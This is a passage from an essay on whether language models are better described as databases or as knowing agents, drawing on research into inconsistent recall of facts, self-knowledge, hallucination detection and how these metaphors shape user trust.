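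A model can do something similar within a conversation. If a user points out that it has given two birthdays for Green, it can compare them and choose one. But its weights stay the same, so the conflict can return in the next chat unless the product saves the correction and adds it to later prompts. Only its developers can make a lasting repair to the model itself. For example, Yu and colleagues made Qwen3-8B more consistent by training it on paraphrases, but the model didn't find the conflicts and decide to remove them.

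### Agent, simulator or database

If developers have to repair a model's inconsistency, they may also be responsible for it. In a paper on model editing, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues compare a language model to an agent, a simulator of many agents and a database. They find evidence for each comparison, but none fits completely.

An agent has one set of beliefs and should keep them consistent. Tuning provides some support for comparing a language model to an agent, since it rewards truthful claims that don't contradict each other. But Hase and colleagues note that nobody knows how far this tuning gives a model beliefs of its own, and they cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models were much less coherent than people.

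The simulator view attributes beliefs to the author whom the model is imitating in a particular context. Many people wrote the training text, so to predict what comes next, a model has to pick up clues about the author, including what the author believes. This view explains Brette's example of a model that describes the Earth as round or flat depending on the prompt. It explains the Green example less convincingly, because there is no obvious reason why people who write "exact" would place her birthday in March and people who write "precise" would place it in February.

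The database comparison fits a model that only stores its training text, but some models are also tuned to be truthful. Hase and colleagues don't know how much of a tuned model's behaviour comes from storage and how much comes from the tuning.

The choice of metaphor affects what counts as a mistake. If the model is an agent, it violates a norm that applies to the model itself when it gives conflicting birthdays for the same person. If it is a simulator, two authors it imitates can disagree without any mistake, just as two characters in a novel can, and only a single imitated author who contradicts himself needs explaining. If it is a database, the people who built it have let conflicting information into it.

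The same uncertainty makes experiments hard to interpret. Hase and colleagues say that when an edited fact fails to carry over to related questions, the cause could be the editing method, the model's limited ability to stay consistent, or its training to imitate text. We can't tell which from a failed edit alone.

Whether a model has beliefs does not determine who is responsible in practice for its errors. Even if a model were an irrational agent, its developers would have chosen to release it, and a user who received a wrong date could reasonably complain to them.

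### Comparing stated probabilities with choices

If a model is an agent with beliefs, its answer to one prompt should let us predict its choice in reply to another. Two 2026 studies tested this with probabilities. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used 200 cases for each of four medical tasks, which covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. Every prompt was repeated five times. One prompt asked for the probability that the patient had the condition. Another, in a separate chat, asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision.

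A stated probability should include everything the model has to go on. Suppose that a model gives 100 patients a 30 per cent chance of heart disease, but diagnoses it in 20 of them and rules it out in the other 80. If its probability leaves nothing out, the 20 should be no more likely to have the disease than the 80. In symbols,

a ⊥ θ | p

which means that the choice a gives no further information about the patient's true condition θ once we know the stated probability p. If the 20 are ill more often, the model's choices reflect something that its stated probability doesn't.

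All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test. To see how serious the failures were, Yamin and colleagues measured how much knowing the model's choice improved predictions of the patient's condition. The table gives averages across the four tasks.

| Model | Reduction in prediction error (%) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9 | 1.3 to 8.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1 | −4.8 to 15.1 |
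| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2 | −1.2 to 13.5 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 15.2 | 6.1 to 24.3 |

The gap was fairly small for three of the four models and clearly larger for Llama-4 Scout. Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' choices shifted in the right direction as their stated probabilities rose. They clearly did in nine combinations and clearly didn't in one, Llama-4 Scout on fever. The other six were consistent with a weaker version of the condition.

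They also reworded the request for a probability to tell the model how they would score its answer. This changed GPT-5's and DeepSeek-R1's answers about as much as repeating the original prompt did, but it changed Llama-4 Scout's answers much more. Comparing rewording with repetition separates the effect of wording from ordinary variation between runs, which Faghih and colleagues' study of paraphrases didn't do.

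The models did worse when Yamin and colleagues tested whether their probabilities were consistent with each other. The overall chance that a patient is ill should equal the average of the chances for patients with and without some further feature, weighted by how common the feature is. The models' errors were usually much larger than those of a conventional statistical method, and no model was best throughout. A model's choices can therefore follow its stated probabilities fairly well even when those probabilities are inconsistent.

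### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked whether a single number could account for a model's answers to many different prompts. They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments.

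Each case came with 16 prompts. In three, the model had to say how likely something was, such as whether a certain player was the werewolf. The other 13 required a decision, and 12 of these covered four decision problems, each framed in three ways. In the first version, the model was instructed to act if the probability was above a threshold. In the second, it could take a bet that won r points if the event happened and lost one point if it didn't. In the third, the penalty for missing a true case was r times the penalty for a false alarm.

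These versions should lead to the same decision. If the probability is p, the bet is worth taking when

rp − (1 − p) > 0, which means p > 1 / (r + 1)

With r = 2, a model should accept the bet whenever it assigns the event a probability above one in three, so the matching threshold prompt used 33.3 per cent.

Smolin and Wilder then supposed that each model had a hidden degree of belief z about each case. For every decision prompt j, they fitted the formula

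logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z)

where logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x / (1 − x), and βⱼ is positive, so that a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. They estimated z from some of the answers about a case and used it to predict the others.

For the most capable models, the estimated belief put two randomly chosen cases in the right order between 80 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Less capable models scored much lower, and coherence generally rose with capability. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

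When the prompt described the decision as a bet, weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would act. This effect was largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models that Smolin and Wilder compared in detail. For the most capable models, Smolin and Wilder could also predict decisions in a form or subject area that they had left out when fitting the formula.

This is the best evidence so far that describing a strong model as having beliefs helps predict what it will do, which is what the intentional stance requires. But it doesn't show that the same models recall facts consistently. The models were judging information given in the prompt, either the patient's details or the record of the game. To give someone's birthday, a model has to recall it from its weights, and there are 365 possible answers, whereas these questions had two.

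The scores also compare different cases with each other. If some patients are young and healthy and others are old with several risk factors, any sensible model will rank most pairs correctly, whatever the wording. Rewording could still change its decisions about borderline patients, and inconsistent retrieval is mostly a problem in such cases.

A simple risk calculator with fixed thresholds would pass these tests too, and few people would say it has beliefs about patients. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models believe anything. Their results are more useful for deciding when talking about a model's beliefs is helpful than for persuading someone who thinks belief requires consciousness or a body.

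They also found that speaking of what "the model" believes may be misleading. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case five separate times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Two chats with the same model can therefore support different beliefs about the same patient, and each chat can be coherent in itself.

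### Broersen's disconnect

A stated belief might predict a model's choices without influencing them. Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, argues that chatbots work this way. His main example is a chatbot that can recite the rules of chess perfectly and play fairly well, but then suddenly makes an illegal move. He argues that this wouldn't happen if the chatbot used the rules it had recited. It learned to recite rules from texts that explain chess and to choose moves from records of games, and nothing connects the two abilities.

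Broersen thinks more training would hide the problem without removing it. Models' statements usually match their behavior because the people who wrote the training text acted on their own knowledge. Broersen imagines training a model on texts that state the rules of chess wrongly but record only legal games. The model would learn both patterns and have no way to detect the conflict.

This thought experiment shows that predicting text doesn't guarantee a connection between stated rules and behaviour, but one might still develop when the training text is mostly consistent. A model might predict both explanations and games more efficiently by using some of the same internal mechanisms for both. Researchers would have to look inside the model to find out whether it does.

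Broersen's strongest claim is that what a chatbot states in a conversation is never the basis for what it does there. Gekhman and colleagues' example of the kings of Nepal counts against this, because related facts in the context helped the model where meaningless text didn't. Smolin and Wilder's results also count against it, because different reasoning about the same case led to different probabilities. Even if the model is only continuing a pattern in the text, as Broersen could reply, the content of that text still affected the answer.

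His argument also applies less directly to birthdays than to chess. He exempts stating facts from the disconnect because stating a fact is itself the behaviour. Llama-2-7B gave three different birthdays for Green, so its statements conflict with each other rather than with an action. An example of a disconnect in his sense would be a model that gives her birthday correctly but then schedules a greeting for the wrong day.

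Broersen considers the objection that people also fail to act on what they know. He replies that when someone points this out, people give reasons or excuses and then change either their behaviour or their view of themselves, whereas a chatbot apologises because its developers trained it to and may then repeat the mistake. Xu and colleagues' results suggest he is too pessimistic about single conversations, since models whose answers had changed in response to misleading text often recovered some of their accuracy when asked to reconsider.

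## Whether models can tell when their recall is unreliable

Inconsistent retrieval would do much less harm if models could tell when their recall was unreliable. Llama-2-7B gave three different birthdays for Eva Green in response to three prompts. If it had replied "I don't know" each time, the user would have avoided the wrong dates without losing a correct one. That reply would also fit both metaphors, because a database returns an empty result when it has no record, and a person who can't recall a birthday can say so.

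Jacomy and Borra doubt that language models can reliably tell when not to trust their recall. Their main example is the singer Jon Micah Sumrall. ChatGPT's answer for his birth date changed from one chat to the next, and so did whether it claimed to be certain. For contrast, they asked about people who don't exist, using names from a random name generator. ChatGPT sometimes replied that it couldn't find any information, as with "Zuhaitz Herry". But they picked these replies by hand, and they note that ChatGPT often made up birth dates for the invented people.

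### Two claims about self-knowledge

Self-knowledge here means a model's ability to tell which facts it can reliably supply. Jacomy and Borra claim that models cannot detect their own inconsistency "out of the box", meaning unless developers add something to them.

Developers had already tried to remedy unreliable recall by training models to recognise the questions they can't answer. Jacomy and Borra argue that whatever a model states about its own knowledge is just more output, so if its other outputs are inconsistent, this output will be exactly as inconsistent, for the same reasons. They add that a model that was always consistent wouldn't need self-knowledge.

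Their own results count against that last remark. Falcon-7B's answers were unanimous for 20 people but wrong for 19 of them, so a perfectly consistent model may still need to recognise that its answers are bad.

The second claim doesn't follow from their argument either, because a model can give unreliable answers and still have a reliable signal that those answers are unreliable. When the leading months are nearly tied, rewording a question can change which one is most probable without any month reaching 50 per cent. A model that declined to answer whenever its best guess fell below 50 per cent would then decline under both wordings.

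Such a signal can still vary with the wording of a question. If the model's best guess had a probability close to 50 per cent, the model might decline under one wording and answer under another. Similarly, in the paraphrase study by Faghih and colleagues, Qwen-3 1.7B often declined a question in one wording and answered it wrongly in another. We need measurements to find out whether self-knowledge varies as much as the answers do.

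### Training a model to predict its own success

One of the first large attempts was *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic. They sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and used the results to label training examples. For example, a question with 20 right answers produced 20 examples labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They added an output to the network and trained it to predict, from the question alone, the share of answers that would be right.

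They then tested the largest model, with 52 billion weights, on new trivia questions. When they compared a question the model usually got right with one it usually got wrong, its predicted probability of answering correctly was higher for the first question 86 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Researchers call this measure AUROC and write it as 0.86. A model can therefore learn to predict which of its answers will be unreliable.

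The skill carried over unevenly to other tasks. After training on trivia alone, the figure was 93 per cent for arithmetic but only 61 per cent for LAMBADA, a test in which the model completes stories. Adding LAMBADA and two other tasks to the training raised the LAMBADA figure to 85 per cent. This supports a weaker objection from Jacomy and Borra, that trained self-knowledge will always have gaps because no training set can cover every kind of question.

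The model might have learned which questions are hard for everyone rather than which ones it can answer. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability that had been trained on different text. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, so its predictions were based at least partly on its own abilities.

Chatbot users wouldn't see this extra output. The researchers had also tried training the model to state its confidence in words, as a percentage, but early experiments didn't show the large gains they had hoped for.

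In another test, the researchers showed the model one of its own answers and asked whether it was true. The model judged short answers better when the prompt also included several other answers it had given to the same question. For example, the prompt might include four different names the model had given for the third president of the United States. A model can therefore use its own inconsistency as evidence, but in this test the researchers had to collect the conflicting answers and put them in the prompt.

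A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70 per cent of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 70 per cent. "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" reports that large pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Tuning with human feedback made their calibration look very poor, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed it. Companies tune the models behind their chatbots, so a chatbot may seem more certain than the pretrained model's probabilities would justify.

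### Asking a model whether it knows

A more direct test is to ask the model whether it knows something. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked a model trivia questions and, separately, whether it knew the answer to each one. The model couldn't see its answer when it made the self-report, so the report couldn't be an attempt to justify that answer.

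They scored the self-reports with a measure from psychology:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

H is the share of correctly answered questions that the model claimed to know, and F is the same share for wrongly answered questions. Φ⁻¹ converts each share into a position on the normal curve. If a model claims knowledge equally often in both cases, d′ is zero. Park and colleagues treat a d′ of about 1 as moderate and 2.5 or more as nearly perfect. The values of H and F in this table are calculated from their published percentages.

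| Model | Questions right (%) | Claimed to know, when right (%) | Claimed to know, when wrong (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85 | 95 | 77 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 97 | 88 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93 | 84 | 53 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 23 | 15 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 3B after training | 51 | 71 | 31 | 1.02 |

GPT-5.2 claimed to know the answers to about three-quarters of the questions it got wrong. When it said it didn't know, it gave the right answer 54 per cent of the time. Its self-reports were somewhat informative, since it claimed knowledge more often when it was right, but a user couldn't safely rely on them. The three commercial models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

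A simpler score, the share of questions on which a model's self-reports matched its results, would have hidden the problem. Gemini 3 Flash scored 91 per cent on this measure, but it answered 93 per cent of the questions correctly, so it would have scored slightly higher by reporting that it knew every answer.

Park and colleagues then trained five small open models to give better self-reports. They made copies of each model with small random changes to the weights, scored every copy, and moved the model's weights towards those of the best-scoring copies. For each question, a copy earned one point for a right answer and one for a self-report that matched the result. If they had rewarded only the match, a model could have scored well by giving wrong answers and reporting that it did not know.

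Training raised d′ from between 0.04 and 0.64 to between 0.89 and 1.02. Part of this gain could have come from learning how to answer one particular prompt, so the researchers tried a prompt that the training hadn't used, which told the model to return "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. With this prompt, Qwen2.5 3B chose correctly between answering and declining on 60 per cent of questions before training and 78 per cent afterwards.

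The strictest score bears most directly on the second claim. It counts a question only if the model's self-report and its choice to answer or decline both match whether it originally got the question right. Training raised this score from 29 to 60 per cent for Qwen2.5 3B. The model's self-knowledge therefore became more consistent across two kinds of prompt, although Jacomy and Borra thought that learning couldn't improve self-consistency. After training, the self-report, the choice or both still failed to match on 40 per cent of questions.

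Park and colleagues also tested whether the model merely claimed to know about familiar subjects. They taught Qwen2.5 1.5B facts about invented events, then trained its self-reports only on ordinary trivia. On the invented events, d′, which measures how well the self-reports distinguished what the model knew from what it didn't, rose from 0.20 to 0.65. This is good evidence that the self-reports had some connection to what the model had just learned. However, they still matched its results only about half the time, so the model must have given the same reply to most of the questions because its threshold for choosing between "yes" and "no" was poorly placed.

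Jacomy and Borra could reply that this is learned behaviour and that real self-knowledge requires introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) reports a related negative result, though it concerns language, not birthdays or other facts about the world. People may not meet the introspection requirement either, if Koriat is right that the feeling of knowing doesn't come from inspecting memory directly. If that feeling counts as self-knowledge in people, a model's signal shouldn't be ruled out merely because the model learned it from examples.

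### Measuring the spread of answers

A program can also look for inconsistency without asking the model about itself. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe a method that works in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same prompt, usually ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer.
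3. Calculate how widely the answers are spread across the groups.

In the simplest version, if pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

S = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Suppose five of ten answers give February, three give March and two give August. The entropy is then about 1.03. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and about 2.30 if they all differed. Jacomy and Borra's consistency index measures much the same thing, but it rises as answers agree more. The main difference is that Jacomy and Borra changed the wording and kept randomness as low as possible, whereas Farquhar and colleagues kept the wording the same and sampled at random.

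Farquhar and colleagues averaged their results over 30 combinations of models and question sets. The models included Llama-2-7B and Falcon-7B. Semantic entropy was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 79 per cent of the time. The figure was 70 per cent for a version of Kadavath and colleagues' method, in which the model judges whether its own answer is true.

They also tested GPT-4 on 150 claims from biographies it had written of 21 little-known people. A program turned each claim into questions, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. How much these answers varied predicted false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true. The system around GPT-4 could therefore detect errors that GPT-4 didn't reliably report when asked.

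The grouping step can go wrong with dates. When some answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998, the program put them in different groups and treated the model as uncertain. A system that checks birthdays would need a rule for comparing a full date with a year.

Semantic entropy also can't detect an error that the model repeats every time, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) adds that small changes to a model can considerably alter the probabilities of its answers, so the entropy may be unreliable.

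The extra answers also cost money, and a program may have to compare every pair, which means 45 comparisons for ten answers. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a statistical method that needs 41 per cent fewer answers on average for the same performance.

### Signals inside the network

Another approach, which takes less computation, is to look for signs of uncertainty in the network before it answers. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity to predict whether the sampled answers would have high or low semantic entropy. The classifiers ranked a high-entropy case above a low-entropy one 70 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the questions. They did only slightly worse with activity from before the model produced the first token of its answer.

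To check that the probe was detecting uncertainty, Kossen and colleagues gave one of the models, Llama-2-7B, a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. The model's accuracy rose from 26 to 78 per cent, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimate of uncertainty also fell, although the probe had not been trained with such passages.

The network can therefore carry information about how much its answers will vary, even if its reply doesn't mention it. This is another reason to reject the idea that models simply can't detect their inconsistency. But a probe can find information that the model makes little use of, so the result doesn't show that Llama-2-7B could have flagged its answer about Green's birthday as unreliable. The probes take almost no computation to run, but they were worse at detecting wrong answers than the methods that sample ten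 answers.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found internal features that indicate whether a model recognises a person or thing. By changing the strength of these features, they could make the model refuse questions about names it recognised or invent facts about names it didn't.

A signal of this kind might explain why ChatGPT sometimes declined to answer about Zuhaitz Herry but gave dates for Sumrall. ChatGPT could name the band Sumrall sang in, so his name was presumably familiar, and that might have been enough to prompt an answer even though ChatGPT couldn't reliably recall his birthday. The signal would then have tracked whether ChatGPT recognized the person, when it needed to track whether ChatGPT could recall the date. Nobody has tested this explanation on ChatGPT.

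### Answering only when paraphrases agree

A system can also decide when to answer by asking the model the same question in several wordings and passing on an answer only if the responses agree. Jacomy and Borra suggest a similar remedy. Their second claim is about what models can learn, so it doesn't rule out software that checks a model from outside.

Their records for Eva Green can serve as an example. Suppose the system asks Llama-2-7B for her birthday in three wordings and requires the same date each time. The wordings below all put the format instruction after her name.

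| Wordings | Dates | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| "precise date", "exact date", "precise birth date" | 6 February, 6 March, 6 August | Declines to answer |
| "exact day", "exact birth date", "exact birth day" | 6 February all three times | Gives 6 February, which is wrong |

Only the first set reveals the conflict. Eight of the 32 wordings have this form and begin with a capital letter, and five of those eight produced 6 February. If the system chose three of the eight at random, there would be an 18 per cent chance that all three would give 6 February. Asking all eight would have revealed the conflict, as would using some of the wordings that start with the format instruction, which gave dates in May or the year 2000. The paraphrases should therefore differ as much as possible, because similar wordings may share the same error.

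Choosing different wordings doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake with all of them. Falcon-7B gave the same wrong date for Roman Tesfaye every time, so the system would have passed it on.

A system that used GPT-4 and answered only when all 32 wordings agreed would have been right about nine times out of ten, but it would have given no answer for many people. If nearly all of GPT-4's outputs contained a date, they can have been unanimous for at most 76 of the 128 people, because any more would have meant more correct dates than GPT-4 produced. The system would then have given no answer for at least 52 people, and GPT-4 may have given the right birthday for some of them in most wordings.

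A system that required unanimity would have sent 32 prompts for each question. Using fewer would be cheaper and would let the system answer more often, but more errors would get through. With later models, the system would still withhold correct answers, including about a third of GPT-4.1's on SimpleQA.

Paraphrasing a question helps to reveal unreliable recall only if the answers to the different wordings are compared. Faghih and colleagues had models paraphrase a question before answering it, with no check on whether different wordings led to the same answer. GPT-4o's wrong answers fell from 25.5 to 18.9 per cent, but its right answers also fell, from 20.9 to 18.4 per cent, because it declined more often. Qwen3 8B became less cautious, and its wrong answers rose from 48.3 to 76.3 per cent.

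Instead of declining to answer, a system that detects a conflict could warn the user or search for better information, as Farquhar and colleagues suggest. A search might find Green's real birthday, while asking Llama-2-7B again is unlikely to settle it. But a system that searches only when the answers conflict won't look up facts that the model consistently gets wrong.

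## Keeping, revising or dropping the metaphors

Jacomy and Borra conclude that inconsistent retrieval "dissipates" the database analogy. For the knowing-agent metaphor, they offer a choice between reconsidering what "knowing" means and abandoning the metaphor. By the end of their essay they have taken the first option, allowing that a model knows a fact when its answers agree well enough to rule out luck.

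The verdicts differ because we expect different things of a person and a database. We are used to people knowing some birthdays and not others, so it seems natural to say that GPT-4 knows when Steve Jobs was born but not when Jon Micah Sumrall was. A database's software handles every record the same way, so nobody has to test each one to find out whether rewording a query will change the result. If rewording changed Sumrall's birthday but not Jobs's, the database would lack the main property that makes databases useful.

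This is a good reason to be stricter with the database metaphor, but a defender could narrow it just as Jacomy and Borra narrow "knowing". GPT-4's answers about Jobs were as consistent as a database's would be, so perhaps it is like a database only for very well-known facts. Jacomy and Borra point out that the narrower meaning of "knowing" also has a drawback. Someone who hears that a model knows things may assume that it also knows what it knows, because people take this for granted in each other. This could be a serious mistake, because models often generate claims to know answers that they get wrong.

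Inconsistent retrieval therefore limits both metaphors, but it doesn't by itself justify keeping one and dropping the other. That choice depends on what people want to use a metaphor for.

### How to judge a metaphor

A useful metaphor helps us predict how a model will answer. The comparison with a poorly indexed database does this badly, because we can use it to explain any wrong answer after we see it.

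A metaphor can also help people predict a model's behavior well and still mislead them about something else. Lin discusses *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline liable for false information from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could bear separate responsibility. People who think of a chatbot as a knowledgeable employee may also assume that, like an employee, it can be responsible for bad advice.

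The database metaphor can lead to different mistakes. Lin quotes a policy in which the academic publisher SAGE warns authors that a language model might reproduce large chunks of existing text without citing it. This does happen, but Lin thinks such warnings encourage people to picture the model as a lookup table. They may then check for copied sentences and overlook the more common problem of a model paraphrasing someone's argument without credit.

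Users also have to be able to apply the metaphor when they need it. A model recalls a fact more reliably if its training text states the fact often, in many wordings and in both orders. But someone who wants to know Eva Green's birthday can't count the sentences about her in a company's training data, and can only guess roughly from how famous she is.

### How metaphors affect users

The errors these metaphors invite matter mainly if the metaphors influence users. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reports a survey that asked what an AI system does when it responds to a prompt. The most popular answer, at 45 per cent, was "looking up the exact answer in a database". Only 28 per cent chose guessing the next words from learned patterns, while 21 per cent chose a script of prewritten responses and 6 per cent thought that a person wrote each answer. Regular users did no better, with 44 per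 cent choosing the database and 27 per cent choosing guessing the next words.

None of these four options describes an agent that knows things, so we can't use the survey to compare the popularity of the two metaphors. People also describe AI quite differently in their own words. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and analysed 11,790 answers from May 2023 to August 2024. They sorted most of these into 20 groups. Tools and brains were the largest, at 10 per cent each, followed by search engines at 9 per cent. Another 5 per cent compared AI to a library or an encyclopedia. One person compared it to an uncle who is right half the time, a metaphor that allows for unreliable answers.

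Cheng and colleagues used a language model to score how human-like each metaphor was. Comparing AI to a teacher counts as human-like, for example, because "He is a teacher" is a more probable sentence than "It is a teacher". Over the period, human-likeness rose by 34 per cent, and comparisons with computers and search engines became less common. If this trend has continued, something closer to the knowing-agent metaphor may be replacing the database metaphor.

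People's metaphors also helped predict how much they trusted AI. Age, gender, ethnicity, use of AI and the date of the survey accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in trust. Adding the metaphors, with their scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence, raised this to 21 per cent. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and people who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less. But the metaphors may not have caused the trust, since someone who already trusts AI is more likely to compare it to a brain.

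An experiment can separate cause from effect by assigning people a metaphor at random. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, with 470 American adults in November 2024. Participants watched either no video or a short one that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. All three videos had the same introduction, conclusion and explanation of how models learn from data.

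The part of the videos that differed followed Daniel Dennett's three ways of explaining behaviour. The machine video explained the mechanism, the tool video explained what models are good for, and the companion video took the intentional stance, describing models as having intentions. The companion video is therefore the closest to the knowing-agent metaphor, although a companion is more than someone who knows facts. No video presented a model as a database.

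Everyone then rated how far language models possess 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or feeling tired, on a seven-point scale. These are the average ratings:

| Capacities | Companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video made people attribute more of a mind to language models, but trust in the answers was lowest after that video, at 4.31 out of 7, and highest after the tool video, at 4.77. A modest-sounding metaphor can therefore encourage more trust than one that makes the model seem human.

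In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of behaviour. For each of eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers, participants read a reply from an invented language model called Theta and then chose an answer. Half of Theta's replies were wrong, and half contained contradictions. One reply contained the claim that people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, followed by the claim that diving was completely banned in the area.

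Participants gave the same answer as Theta 85 per cent of the time when its reply was consistent and 62 per cent when it contradicted itself. Overall, the choice of video made no significant difference, with average agreement between 74 and 77 per cent in all four groups. But contradictions reduced agreement more among people who had watched the machine video, from 87 to 57 per cent.

This is some evidence that describing a model as a machine makes people more alert to inconsistency. However, the participants could see both halves of each contradiction in a single reply. Someone who asks Llama-2-7B for Green's birthday and gets 6 February doesn't see that adding the word "exact" to the question would have produced 6 March. They would have to ask again in different words to discover the conflict, and the experiment didn't test whether any metaphor makes people do that.

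### Keeping each metaphor for limited uses

One option is to use each metaphor only where it works. The knowing-agent metaphor is a fairly good guide to what a coding agent will do next, and to what a strong model will decide about a patient whose details are in the prompt. The database metaphor helps an engineer work out whether a wrong answer comes from a missing fact or a failure to recall it. Neither is a reliable guide to how a model will answer a question about an obscure person's birthday.

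This arrangement suits people who can tell which case they are in. An engineer knows whether the product searched the web and can repeat a question a hundred times. An ordinary user may ask the same assistant to fix a program and then to name a minor politician's birthplace, and nothing in the second answer shows that the metaphor that worked for the first no longer applies. Ordinary users could only apply very simple limits. "Trust it as a database for famous people" comes close to a workable rule, but even GPT-4 gave the same wrong date every time for some of the people in the birthday experiment.

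Limited use works better as a rule for writers and researchers. Lin recommends that they reserve words like "belief", "desire" and "intention" for functional roles they have carefully specified. A researcher who has explained that an agent "intends" to do whatever comes next in its plan could then write that a coding agent "intends" to run a test, without implying anything about what the agent experiences.

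### Adding a qualification

Another option is to keep using a metaphor everywhere but redefine its main term. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) do this with "agent" in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, which discusses AI systems that may come to act as scientists, journalists or archivists. They define an epistemic AI agent as a system that can pursue goals such as acquiring knowledge without sustained human input, and that actively shapes the information around it. They leave open whether such a system has justified beliefs, because they think its effects on people matter more for ethics and safety.

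The definition fits their purpose, because an AI system that writes thousands of encyclopedia articles will spread its errors whether or not it believes them. But the definition doesn't predict whether a system's answers will stay the same when a question is reworded, since a system could meet both conditions and still give three different birthdays for Green. Marchal and colleagues therefore add separate requirements for trustworthy agents, including demonstrable competence. They also use the database metaphor in a footnote, where they describe models as storing vast amounts of information that people can extract by asking questions.

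Jacomy and Borra's qualified sense of "know" covers rewording, because they don't credit a model with knowledge unless it passes a test of this. Their version gives better predictions but is harder to use. "GPT-4 knows when Steve Jobs was born" is shorthand for the result of 32 prompts. Unless the qualification is stated alongside that sentence, someone who hears it will probably understand "knows" in the ordinary way.

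### What the replacement metaphors predict

There are other metaphors for language models besides the database and the knowing agent, and some are already popular. Each implies its own prediction about what should happen when a user rewords a question, although none was designed to do so.

**Lossy compression.** In a New Yorker essay of February 2023, the writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. A JPEG file takes up less space than the original because it leaves out some detail. Language models also keep far less than they were trained on, so compression describes part of what training does. If the metaphor holds, details should disappear first, so a model might retain someone's birth year but lose the day.

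Jacomy and Borra checked this using the spread of dates in the birthday experiment. GPT-4's narrow spread fits the prediction, but Llama-2-7B's dates, which span decades, don't. The check is indirect because it compares the dates with each other rather than with the true date, so a model that always gave the same wrong date would pass. Green's birthday fits the metaphor better, because most of the full dates Llama-2-7B gave for it had the right year.

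However, a JPEG looks the same each time someone opens it, so the metaphor, taken literally, predicts a roughly right answer that doesn't change with the wording of the question. To account for inconsistent retrieval, we would have to add that the question affects how the model fills in missing detail. The metaphor can also lead people to expect visible blur where detail is missing. "6 February 1980" looks as precise as a correct date, so a user can't see that the model filled in the month.

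Emily Bender and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. They described a model as stitching together pieces of language without reference to meaning. If only the form of the words matters, two differently worded questions with the same meaning are different inputs, and their answers may not match. The parrot metaphor predicts Green's birthdays better than either original metaphor does.

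The parrot metaphor works less well for the facts on which models are consistent. "24 February 1955" plausibly follows Steve Jobs's name so often in the training text that any wording of the question will produce it, but this explanation depends on how often the text states a fact, which the image of a parrot doesn't convey. "Stochastic" can also mislead, because it suggests that chance caused the variation, and random sampling doesn't explain why the answers for Green's birthday vary.

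Jacomy and Borra's main objection is practical. Their students have seen ChatGPT succeed at tasks they thought computers couldn't do. When experts tell them that ChatGPT is incapable of meaning by design, they have to set aside their own experience and accept an argument they don't fully understand. They may then wonder whether a stochastic parrot could know things after all. Lin adds that Bender and colleagues were making a wider argument about the scale of models, the origin of their data and the harms of human-like text. People later turned the phrase "stochastic parrot" into a complete theory of language models.

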